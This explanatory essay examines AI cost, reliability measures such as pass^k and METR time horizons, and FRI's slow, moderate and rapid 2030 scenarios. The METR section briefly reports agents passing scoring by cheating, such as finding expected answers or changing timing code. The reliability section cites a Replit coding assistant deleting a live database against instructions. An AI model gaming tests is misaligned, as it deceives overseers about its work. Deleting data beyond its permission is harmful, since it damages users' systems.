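Astra's average was three percentage points higher than Sol's, but it cost more than four times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average and cost $105.08 per attempt, less than half as much as Astra, even though it used more than twice as many tokens. Token counts are therefore a poor substitute for dollars when comparing models from different developers.

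These costs exclude hardware. The scores also can't serve as p in the formula, because an average score of 44% doesn't necessarily mean that 44% of attempts produced something usable. Still, $234.63 pays for less than four hours of work by a developer who earns $60 an hour. For any job that would take the developer longer than that, Astra's model cost is already below the developer's pay, and the harder question is whether the work is good enough.

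Extra computing brings diminishing gains on this benchmark. Sol scored 14.7 for about $1.40 with 1/32 of its full computing allowance. The full allowance cost about 37 times as much but raised the score less than threefold.

But more reasoning doesn't always cost more. When ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much in total as no reasoning effort, perhaps because a model that plans its moves needs fewer of them.

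### The hourly cost of AI agents

A model's most impressive results may cost more than any employer would pay. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern in December 2025 about the work of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons had been growing exponentially, and in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost of reaching them was growing even faster.

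He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon, divided by the hours a human would need for that task. Dividing by the human's hours avoids the problem with FRI's wording. An AI that spends $100 on a job that takes a human eight hours costs $12.50 an hour on this measure, however long the AI runs. Comparing that rate with the human's hourly wage gives the same result as comparing the total costs.

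METR's total spending was a poor guide to these costs because METR runs each model until its results stop improving, and sometimes well past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart showing how several models' time horizons grew with spending. For each model, he found the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less and less to the time horizon.

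At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. But the models were much more expensive near the limits of their ability. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour where its results began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

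Half of the attempts at these horizons fail, so the formula for a usable result applies. A 45-minute task costs $90 in human labour at Ord's rate and about $10 with GPT-5, so trying GPT-5 first saves money as long as a check costs less than about $35. A two-hour task costs $240 with either a human or GPT-5. Trying GPT-5 first would cost $360 on average, even with free checking, because a human would still do half of the tasks.

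Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with time horizons, and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, and that some of the curves jumped at the end because the models held back their answers. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also appeared to be estimates based on an older model, and could have been several times too high. The possible overestimate matters a great deal because the most alarming figures are for OpenAI's models. All of the models on the chart are also at least a year old, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what current agents cost.

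Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a different objection. Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best when it came out, so his comparison couldn't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. The cost falls as chips improve and as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, produce each token with less computing, and teach models to reason more concisely.

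In the article's FrontierMath example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell by less than the token count did, about two-thirds in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year.

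Its article also cautions that the measured fall in cost may be larger than the fall for real work, because models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent.

The two arguments are mostly compatible, because the cost of the hardest task AI can do may rise each year while the cost of the previous year's hardest task falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends in a large collection of benchmark prices. The price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the price of running the leading models rose three- to 18-fold a year as they became larger and did more reasoning.

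A forecaster who extends METR's time horizons to 2030 and assumes that today's prices per task will still hold could underestimate or overestimate costs. The newest abilities may be very expensive at first, and older ones may cost almost nothing.

### How fast prices fall

Estimates of the fall in price differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues track the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they attribute about 1.3-fold of the yearly fall to better hardware and about threefold to better algorithms. The estimate for algorithms covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between developers might otherwise distort the result. This estimate is quite uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it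 is 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

Zhu estimates the price of a token after adjusting for the ability of the model that produces it. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens, and a much better one is released at the same price. An index that follows each model separately will show no change, but Zhu's will show a fall in price because buyers now get more for their money. Zhu's index combines 21,024 posted prices with an ability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

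From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell by about 40% a year. Following each model separately gave a fall of only about 7%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline happened in two months, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

A 40% fall is far smaller than a fivefold (80%) fall. Zhu covers models at every price, while the estimates of faster declines mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches some threshold. FRI's rule depends on the cheapest capable model, because a single system is enough to satisfy it.

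But completing a job is different from producing a token or reaching a benchmark score. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, claimed that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use had grown faster than token prices had dropped.

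Zhu withdrew that claim in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. One version of the calculation shows the price per completed task rising, another shows it falling, and none rules out a flat price. The study therefore does not establish how that price is changing, and it is not evidence that the fall has stopped.

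Emberson and Roodman's result, which Zhu also reports, is much more optimistic. They search across models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, and estimate that its cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's data aren't enough to test this estimate, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level of performance.

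Total spending on AI doesn't show how much AI costs per job. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Spending may have risen because companies were paying more for each job, or because they were giving AI many more jobs since each one was cheap.

The rate at which costs fall matters most for abilities that are very expensive when they first appear. If an AI system does a job at 100 times the human cost, and its cost falls by a constant factor f each year, it will take log(100)/log(f) years to match the human cost.

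| Fall in cost | Wait for cost parity |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold a year | 2.0 years |
| 5-fold a year | 2.9 years |
| 40% a year | 9.0 years |

The last row is only an illustration, since Zhu's figure is for tokens rather than tasks, and Zhu warns against using it to forecast. But even the difference between a 13-fold and a fivefold yearly fall can change the outcome of FRI's question. If a system first did the job in January 2029, a 13-fold yearly fall would bring it to cost parity around October 2030, shortly before the panel's judgment that December. With a fivefold fall, it wouldn't reach cost parity until late 2031.

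## What it means to match human reliability

FRI's second condition is vaguer than its first. FRI calls reliability "context-dependent" and uses professionals as the usual standard. Its household-robot question required success in more than 99% of attempts, but FRI set no such figure for the scenarios.

Suppose a company is thinking of using an AI system to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. "Reliable" could mean several things:

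- Average success: the system enters a high share of invoices correctly.
- Consistency: it produces the same result if it processes the same invoice again.
- Robustness: it still works when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices or the accounting software is slow to respond.
- Predictability: it reports low confidence on the invoices it gets wrong, so that someone can check them.
- Limited harm: its errors are misspelt street names rather than duplicate payments.

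*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four aspects of reliability from average success, which is all that benchmarks usually report. The four are drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can be catastrophic.

### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, in equal numbers of ten kinds, and is choosing between two systems. The selective system always enters nine kinds correctly but always fails on the tenth, invoices in foreign currencies. The erratic system has a 90% chance of entering any invoice correctly, so both systems average 90%.

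The company could use the selective system straight away by sending the 100 foreign-currency invoices to a bookkeeper and leaving the rest to the AI. The erratic system also makes about 100 mistakes a month, but they could be in any of the 1,000 invoices, so someone would have to check them all.

The erratic system is better if software rejects every faulty entry and trying again is cheap. A second attempt would raise its success rate to 99%, but the selective system would stay at 90%.

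FRI applies its rule to each task separately, so the two systems could get different results depending on how tasks are defined. Suppose professional bookkeepers correctly enter 97% of invoices of each kind. If each kind counts as a separate task, the selective system meets the reliability condition on nine tasks and the erratic system on none. If "entering invoices" counts as a single task, neither system meets the condition.

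### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate these systems. The first, pass@k (read "pass at k"), is the probability of at least one success in k tries. The other, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k tries succeed. If each try at a task has an independent probability p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At 90% per try, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To get a score for a whole benchmark, researchers calculate the measure for each task and average the results. This is how the two invoice systems compare over eight tries:

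| Measure | Selective system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | 90% | More than 99.99% |
| Eight successes in eight | 90% | 43% |

A bookkeeper with an independent 90% chance of getting each invoice right would get eight in a row right only 43% of the time, so the erratic system's 43% doesn't show that it is less reliable than a person. A fair test of FRI's condition would compare the AI's pass^8 with the professionals' pass^8, but benchmarks rarely report the human figure.

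Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), a simulation of customer service. An AI agent talks to a customer over several turns, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings according to a company's policy. The measure suits customer service because many people bring the same problem. If eight customers ask to cancel the same kind of ticket, pass^8 is the chance that the agent handles all eight requests correctly. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

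Some apparent failures on τ-bench were caused by errors in the benchmark. Of its 50 airline tasks, 24 had problems such as wrong answers in the answer key or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Success rates were significantly higher on these tasks. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. But consistency did not reliably improve, perhaps because the same correct answer can be marked wrong every time when the key is wrong.

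### Tests of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Besides the 26 τ-bench tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times.

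Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most probable output at each step instead of sampling at random. Results still varied between runs, because small differences in rounding and server load can change a model's output. All the models were only modestly consistent, and many agents that could do a task often failed to do it again. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order. Their computing use also varied greatly, especially on GAIA, so a system's cost can be as unpredictable as its success.

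The paper's consistency score has a drawback for anyone interested in FRI's rule, because it treats consistent failure the same as consistent success. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If a developer improved a model from 10% success on every task to 50%, its consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0.

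Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Smaller models may also fail the same way more often, which can count as consistency because the researchers designed their score to be independent of ability. That independence is useful for studying consistency by itself, but professionals wouldn't consider a colleague reliable for getting the same job wrong every time.

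To measure robustness, the researchers reran the tasks under altered conditions and divided the new success rate by the original one, capped at 1. A model that fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models performed well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a serious weakness in customer service, where companies can't control how customers phrase their requests.

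Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated model succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. A model discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. The erratic invoice system would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence on every invoice, but the company wouldn't know which ones to check. If the system reported lower confidence on the 100 invoices it got wrong than on any of the others, a bookkeeper could check only those 100, and the system would be as useful as the selective one.

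Recent models had become noticeably better at estimating how often they fail (calibration). Their ability to identify which attempts had failed (discrimination) had generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of jobs therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%, though few employers would consider the two equally good. The paper cites incidents such as a coding assistant from the company Replit deleting a live database despite instructions not to.

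The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common problem was wrong charges and refunds. Another AI model judged the violations, so these results depend on that model's reliability.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over 24 months of model releases. This is good evidence that higher success rates don't automatically bring consistency or robustness. It is weaker evidence about FRI's condition. The overall score deliberately excludes the share of tasks that agents complete, so a model could match more professionals each year while its reliability score stayed the same. The researchers also didn't test people, and they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

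### METR's time horizon

METR measures how average success changes as tasks get longer. Its tasks mostly involve software, and a program can score most of them. METR calculates a model's time horizon in three steps.

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed under test conditions.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually several times each.
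3. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each length of task, measured in human time.

The curve can be written as:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the success rate is 80%. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the AI may take much less time to do the same task.

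The results depend partly on the set of tasks. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, the figure Karger and colleagues used to quiz their respondents on AI's abilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks and raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Newer models have reached the limits of these tasks. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the results provide little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR published figures for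 GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but didn't consider them robust.

Cheating makes the estimates still less certain. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or changing the code that measures its speed. METR usually counts cheating it detects as failure. Suppose that, in 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, an agent succeeds honestly 40 times, passes by cheating 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 60% if it counts cheating as success, and 50% if it leaves those attempts out. The estimated time horizon could therefore be below eight hours, above it or exactly at it, depending on how METR treats cheating.

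The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that it may extend to several years for software tasks that are easy to check, if the AI has roughly the budget a human would need for the same work. But it estimates a much shorter horizon at high reliability, such as 90%.

These large numbers may make the work seem harder than it is. The page for *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes another way to measure a task, by how long each person would have to work on it if unlimited people could take turns. Rewriting a large program might take one engineer 2,000 hours. But if the program comes with thousands of tests and a working version to copy, a newcomer could fix one failing test in an afternoon and hand the job to the next person,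 so the task's length by this measure is closer to an afternoon than to a year.

A forecaster who relies on time horizons must therefore choose a task length, a success rate and a kind of task. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* tries to predict when AI will be able to do the work of a company's best engineer, but much faster. It considers both the time horizon and the reliability on METR's tasks that this would require.

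### The constant-failure-rate model

It would be convenient to calculate the horizon for any success rate from the 50% horizon. Ord proposed a way to do so in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

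success = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Solving the equation for t gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate:

t = h × log₂(1/success)

This puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon at 0.15 times and the 99% horizon at 0.0145 times. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 14 minutes. To do eight-hour jobs at 99% reliability, it would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks. The 50% horizon has to double about six times before the 99% horizon is as long as the 50% horizon was at the start.

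METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit this model well. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The next table compares Ord's model with the curve that has b of about 0.58 and passes through both of METR's figures.

| Human time for the task | Success under Ord's model | Success on METR's curve |
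|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's model predicted. METR's 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this one model's results aren't enough to tell whether the failure rate is constant. But they show that inferring high reliability from a 50% horizon is risky.

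One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 40 hours on the other half, and Ord's model is exactly right for each group. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 20 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes, about half of the 45 minutes that a single constant rate would predict. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, but its success on long easy tasks keeps the overall rate up.

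Correcting mistakes would also break the assumption. An agent that can run tests and repair its code might make dozens of errors during a long job and still finish it. In work without such checks, an early error is more likely to go uncorrected.

The two approaches differ most at the success rates that matter for unsupervised work. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve to 99% gives about seven seconds, which is too short to mean much. Flaws in the benchmark can dominate the results at this level. If the scoring is wrong for 2% of short tasks, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

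### Half of all freelance jobs

In FRI's slow scenario, AI can handle "roughly half" of the freelance programming jobs that would have taken an experienced person about eight hours in 2025. This could mean that AI does half the jobs reliably, or that it attempts every job and succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon encourages the second reading because a model with an eight-hour horizon has an average success rate of 50% on eight-hour tasks.

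FRI's reliability condition supports the stricter reading. If freelancers complete 95% of the jobs they accept, AI "can" do a job only if it would succeed at least 95% of the time, and it must meet that standard on about half of all eight-hour jobs. A system that succeeds half the time on every job can't do any of them in this sense.

Suppose AI always succeeds on 30 of 100 jobs, has an even chance on another 40, and always fails on the remaining 30. It completes 50 jobs on average, as we would expect from an eight-hour time horizon, but it matches a freelancer's reliability on only 30. METR's average would be the same for a system that does 50 jobs perfectly and fails on the other 50.

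This matters for forecasts because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Someone who read the scenario as "every job, half the time" might conclude that AI had met this part of it by early 2026, if METR's tasks were similar enough to freelance work. The same result could reasonably lead someone who required a freelancer's reliability on each job to conclude that it hadn't.

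Even the stricter reading doesn't require anyone to know in advance which half of the jobs AI can do. A customer would need to know that to decide which jobs to give it, or would need a cheap way to tell good work from bad.

### How often professionals fail

All of these comparisons depend on how often professionals fail, which AI benchmarks seldom measure. METR bases its task times on people who succeeded, so a "four-hour task" is one that took them about four hours, regardless of how many others gave up or got it wrong. An AI that succeeds at such a task 70% of the time is more reliable than qualified people if only 60% of them can finish it, but far less reliable if 98% can.

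In his article on half-lives, Ord also looked at METR's human results. As tasks got longer, people's success rate seemed to fall more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord was cautious about this finding because the data were limited. If it is right, an AI could match professionals on short tasks but fall further behind them as tasks get longer.

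Test conditions can make people look less reliable than they are at work. A programmer who takes on an unfamiliar task for a research project can't ask the customer to clarify vague instructions, and has less to lose by giving up. Professionals also turn down jobs they don't expect to finish. A freelancer's 95% success rate on accepted jobs might be much lower if she had to attempt every job on the market, the way an AI agent attempts every task in a benchmark.

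Detecting small differences in reliability also takes a lot of testing. If freelancers complete 95 of 100 jobs and an AI completes 90, chance could easily explain the gap. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000.

Attempting each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 attempts. An AI that succeeded every time could still have a failure rate of about 2%, and the real uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same task aren't independent samples of customer service. That many attempts may be enough to compare an AI with a profession that fails one time in ten, but not with one that fails one time in a thousand.

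Required reliability is far higher where failures can kill. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no practical number of test flights could confirm. Aviation and nuclear engineers instead study in advance how a system could fail and how likely each failure is.

### FRI's question about oversight

Karger and colleagues asked respondents separately about AI systems that could work largely unsupervised. Respondents estimated the probability that, at the end of 2030, the median member of an expert panel would agree that the leading AI systems "generally implement human-requested tasks correctly, avoiding obvious harms" and "require minimal oversight for most tasks". The panel would include economists, AI policy experts and AI experts from universities and industry.

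Reliability in this statement means more than average success. Avoiding obvious harms depends on how severe the failures are. Minimal oversight requires very few failures or a dependable way to identify them, since otherwise someone would have to check everything.

But the question doesn't compare the AI with a human. A law firm's junior staff may draft contracts competently and still have a partner review every one. An AI that drafted contracts as well as they do could pass the parity test and still need as much oversight. Conversely, where mistakes hardly matter, people might leave an AI unsupervised even if it made more mistakes than a professional.

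It also refers to leading AI systems in general, whereas the parity test needs only one system that can do the task. "Most tasks" could mean most requests people make or most kinds of work they do. If 90% of requests were for short emails and summaries, AI could handle most requests unsupervised but still need close supervision in most occupations.

Whether an imperfect system is useful can depend on how much oversight it has. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It could be a good assistant to a programmer who reviews its code before using it, but if it issued refunds by itself, every failure would reach a customer.

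## The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

FRI uses two conditions to judge whether AI can do the tasks described in the scenario texts. Each text describes AI at the end of 2030 in a few paragraphs, covering the five indicators in roughly the same order but without headings. Some tasks could go under more than one indicator. Booking a holiday, for example, takes both problem-solving and agency.

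| Indicator | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews and help with data, but few new and workable ideas | Largely autonomous laboratories quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days, and produce revolutionary technologies |
| Problem-solving | About half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs; most customer complaints | Almost all programming jobs of up to five days; nearly all customer service | No human does better at freelance programming, customer service, paralegal or clerical work |
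| Creativity | Respectable short stories; novels that need heavy rewriting; a song as good as a major label's release | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing; a song as good as the labels' best | A Pulitzer-standard novel and a film of it; an album as good as a Grammy Album of the Year |
| Agency | Well-defined errands of up to an hour; booking a week's holiday | Rearranging the holiday when plans go wrong; running projects that last several days | Negotiating contracts, launching marketing campaigns and managing whole companies |
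| Robotics | Coffee and dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with some help; no car that can drive everywhere | The same chores in any US home, at human speed; cars that can go anywhere a human driver can | Chores and plumbing repairs in any home in the world; cars 99.9% safer than human drivers |

### How the scenarios differ

From slow to rapid, the tasks become more demanding in six ways:

- Length: AI does eight-hour programming jobs in the slow scenario and five-day jobs in the moderate one. The rapid scenario sets no limit.
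- Share: AI can do about half of those eight-hour jobs in the slow scenario, and almost all jobs of up to five days in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, no freelancer outperforms it.
- Quality: AI's novels need heavy rewriting, then only a normal edit, and finally are good enough to win a major prize.
- Speed: household robots are slower than most people, then as fast, then faster.
- Independence: humans run the laboratories in the slow scenario, assist autonomous systems in the moderate one, and mostly set the high-level vision in the rapid one.
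- Settings: robots work in some modern homes, then in any American home, and then in any home in the world, where they put the dishes away according to local custom.

Several of these often change at once, which makes the gaps between scenarios larger than they look. When task length rises fivefold, from eight hours to five days (40 working hours), the share of jobs also rises from half to almost all. Suppose these shares are average success rates, and "almost all" means 90% of five-day jobs. Under Ord's constant-failure-rate model, AI's 50% time horizon would then have to rise from eight hours to about 263 hours, a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings.

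AI could also exceed the slow scenario in one respect but fall short of the moderate one in another. A system that did 95% of eight-hour jobs and 30% of five-day jobs would be between the two, and the texts don't specify which is closer.

### Tasks that don't fit the parity test

The parity test works well for much of the slow scenario. A freelance programming job has a price and a typical failure rate, so forecasters can compare an AI with the people who do such jobs. The test works less well for the scenario's examples of work that would be unacceptable from a professional, such as novels with plot holes and housework by robots that need help with a dishwasher.

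It isn't clear how to apply the parity test to such a robot. The robot fails if the task is to load a dishwasher, because a kitchen worker can do that in an unfamiliar kitchen without help. It might succeed if the task is to load one slowly, in a familiar kitchen, with someone standing by, but nobody does that for a living, so there is no professional standard to match. The sensible approach is probably to ignore the parity test here and ask whether robots are about as good as the text describes.

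The summary at the start of the slow scenario adds to the confusion by describing AI's creative work as "mediocre", although later in the scenario AI makes a song that listeners judge to be as good as a major label's. FRI may have been thinking mainly of the novels.

Other sentences describe what AI can't do. In the slow scenario, AI rarely has new and workable ideas for difficult problems, and no car has reached Level 5, the standard for cars that can drive themselves wherever a typical skilled driver could. The parity test works for these claims, but the result can be odd. If a car could drive itself anywhere but the computing it needed cost more than a driver's salary, FRI's rule would not count the capability as achieved, so the statement that no car has reached Level 5 would still count as true.

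The rapid scenario often requires far more than parity with humans. If "99.9% safer" means 99.9% fewer crashes, self-driving taxis could have only one crash for every 1,000 that human drivers have over the same distance. Taxis that had 100 crashes for every 1,000 human crashes would easily meet the reliability condition, but they would still crash 100 times as often as the scenario allows.

Suppose AI and robots could do every job in the economy exactly as well, as cheaply and as reliably as an average professional in 2025. They would pass the parity test on every ordinary job and probably transform the economy. But they would not write prize-winning novels or outperform the best programmers, so a strict reader could still say the rapid scenario had not happened.

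The rapid scenario may require less than parity in one place, because its household robots only have to repair plumbing faster and more reliably than "most humans", not than plumbers.

### Uneven progress and the best match

Each scenario makes about a dozen separate claims. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, all 12 would be true only about 7% of the time. The claims aren't independent, since a breakthrough in AI would probably help with several tasks, but a scenario is still unlikely to be right on every claim.

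FRI told respondents that progress might be slow in some areas and faster in others, and asked which scenario matched best "in sum". It did not give them a rule for weighing one area against another.

In a hypothetical December 2030, no human freelancer can outperform AI at programming, but household robots can't unload a dishwasher even in a tidy modern kitchen. A panelist gives each indicator 0 points if it is below the slow level, 1 if it has reached slow, 2 for moderate, and 3 for rapid.

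| Indicator | Level reached | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Moderate | 2 |
| Problem-solving | Rapid | 3 |
| Creativity | Moderate | 2 |
| Agency | Rapid | 3 |
| Robotics | Below slow | 0 |

The best match depends on how the panelist combines the points:

- With equal weights, the average is 2, which is moderate.
- With 40% each for problem-solving and agency, 10% each for research and creativity, and nothing for robotics, the average is 2.8, which is closest to rapid.
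- With 60% for robotics and 10% for each of the others, the average is 1, which is slow.
- A panelist who thinks general progress depends on the weakest area would also choose slow, because there is no lower option.

All four results come from the same facts about AI, and even the points are debatable. Factory robots might meet the slow scenario's description. If they do, someone who cared more about factories than kitchens would give robotics a higher score. The scoring also counts the step from slow to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to rapid, though the second step may be much larger.

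Karger and colleagues did ask for weights, but for a different purpose. They had respondents divide 100 points among the five indicators according to their importance for AI's economic impact. They asked which indicator would have the biggest effect if it alone advanced from its current level, and advised respondents not to spend much time on the question.

These weights can't determine the best match. An economist might give robotics 50 points because so many jobs involve physical work, and still consider AI progress rapid in a world with excellent software and clumsy robots. The answers also depend on what AI can already do. If it is already good at writing, further progress in creativity may add little to the economy, even if creativity as a whole is very valuable.

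### The dispute over the lowest scenario

Soon after FRI published its panel's first results in November 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. The post described that scenario as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human-level abilities. No scenario matched the view of respondents who expected AI to stagnate.

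Calling the slow scenario AGI seems exaggerated, because its AI has few original ideas and its robots need supervision. But it includes advances that a sceptic could reasonably doubt. The critic later pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, about 18 months after the scenario's date. That comparison depends on how one interprets the two descriptions.

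The critic's main worry was anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards the figures or options they are shown. If the lowest option includes household robots and AI that does half of all day-long programming jobs, the moderate scenario may look like a cautious middle choice. To show how much wording can matter, the critic cited a 2023 FRI survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events.

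One of the FRI report's authors replied in the comments, speaking personally rather than for the institute. The author accepted that framing could affect the answers, but argued that the extinction example reflects a particular difficulty in measuring very small probabilities. The author also defended the list of scenarios:

- A longer list would take more effort to answer, and tired respondents give worse answers.
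- "Best matching" covers outcomes outside the range. Stagnation would count as slow, and progress beyond the rapid scenario would count as rapid.
- FRI did not design this question to study outcomes outside the range, and other questions in the survey cover more possibilities.
- Some panelists had the opposite complaint and thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The first point has some merit. Five indicators at three levels give 243 possible combinations, and adding a fourth level for stagnation would give 1,024. But the critic was asking to replace the lowest scenario, not to add another.

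The point about "best matching" explains how the panel should classify stagnation in 2030, but it doesn't address anchoring. FRI could test for anchoring by randomly giving half of the respondents a fourth option, in which AI barely improves. Suppose respondents with the original three options give average answers of 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. If those with the fourth option average 10% stagnation, 20% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid, the extra option has only divided the slow scenario's share. If their averages for moderate and rapid are instead 40% and 15%, the choice of options has affected how likely people think faster progress is.

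Combining stagnation with slow progress also makes some of the economic forecasts harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues asked for economic growth "assuming the slow AI progress scenario". A respondent might expect 1.6% growth if AI stagnates and 2.2% if it progresses as the slow scenario's text describes, and consider the two equally likely. Their answer would be 2.2% if they took "slow" to mean only what the text describes, but 1.9%, the average, if they took it to mean every outcome that the text matches best, including stagnation.

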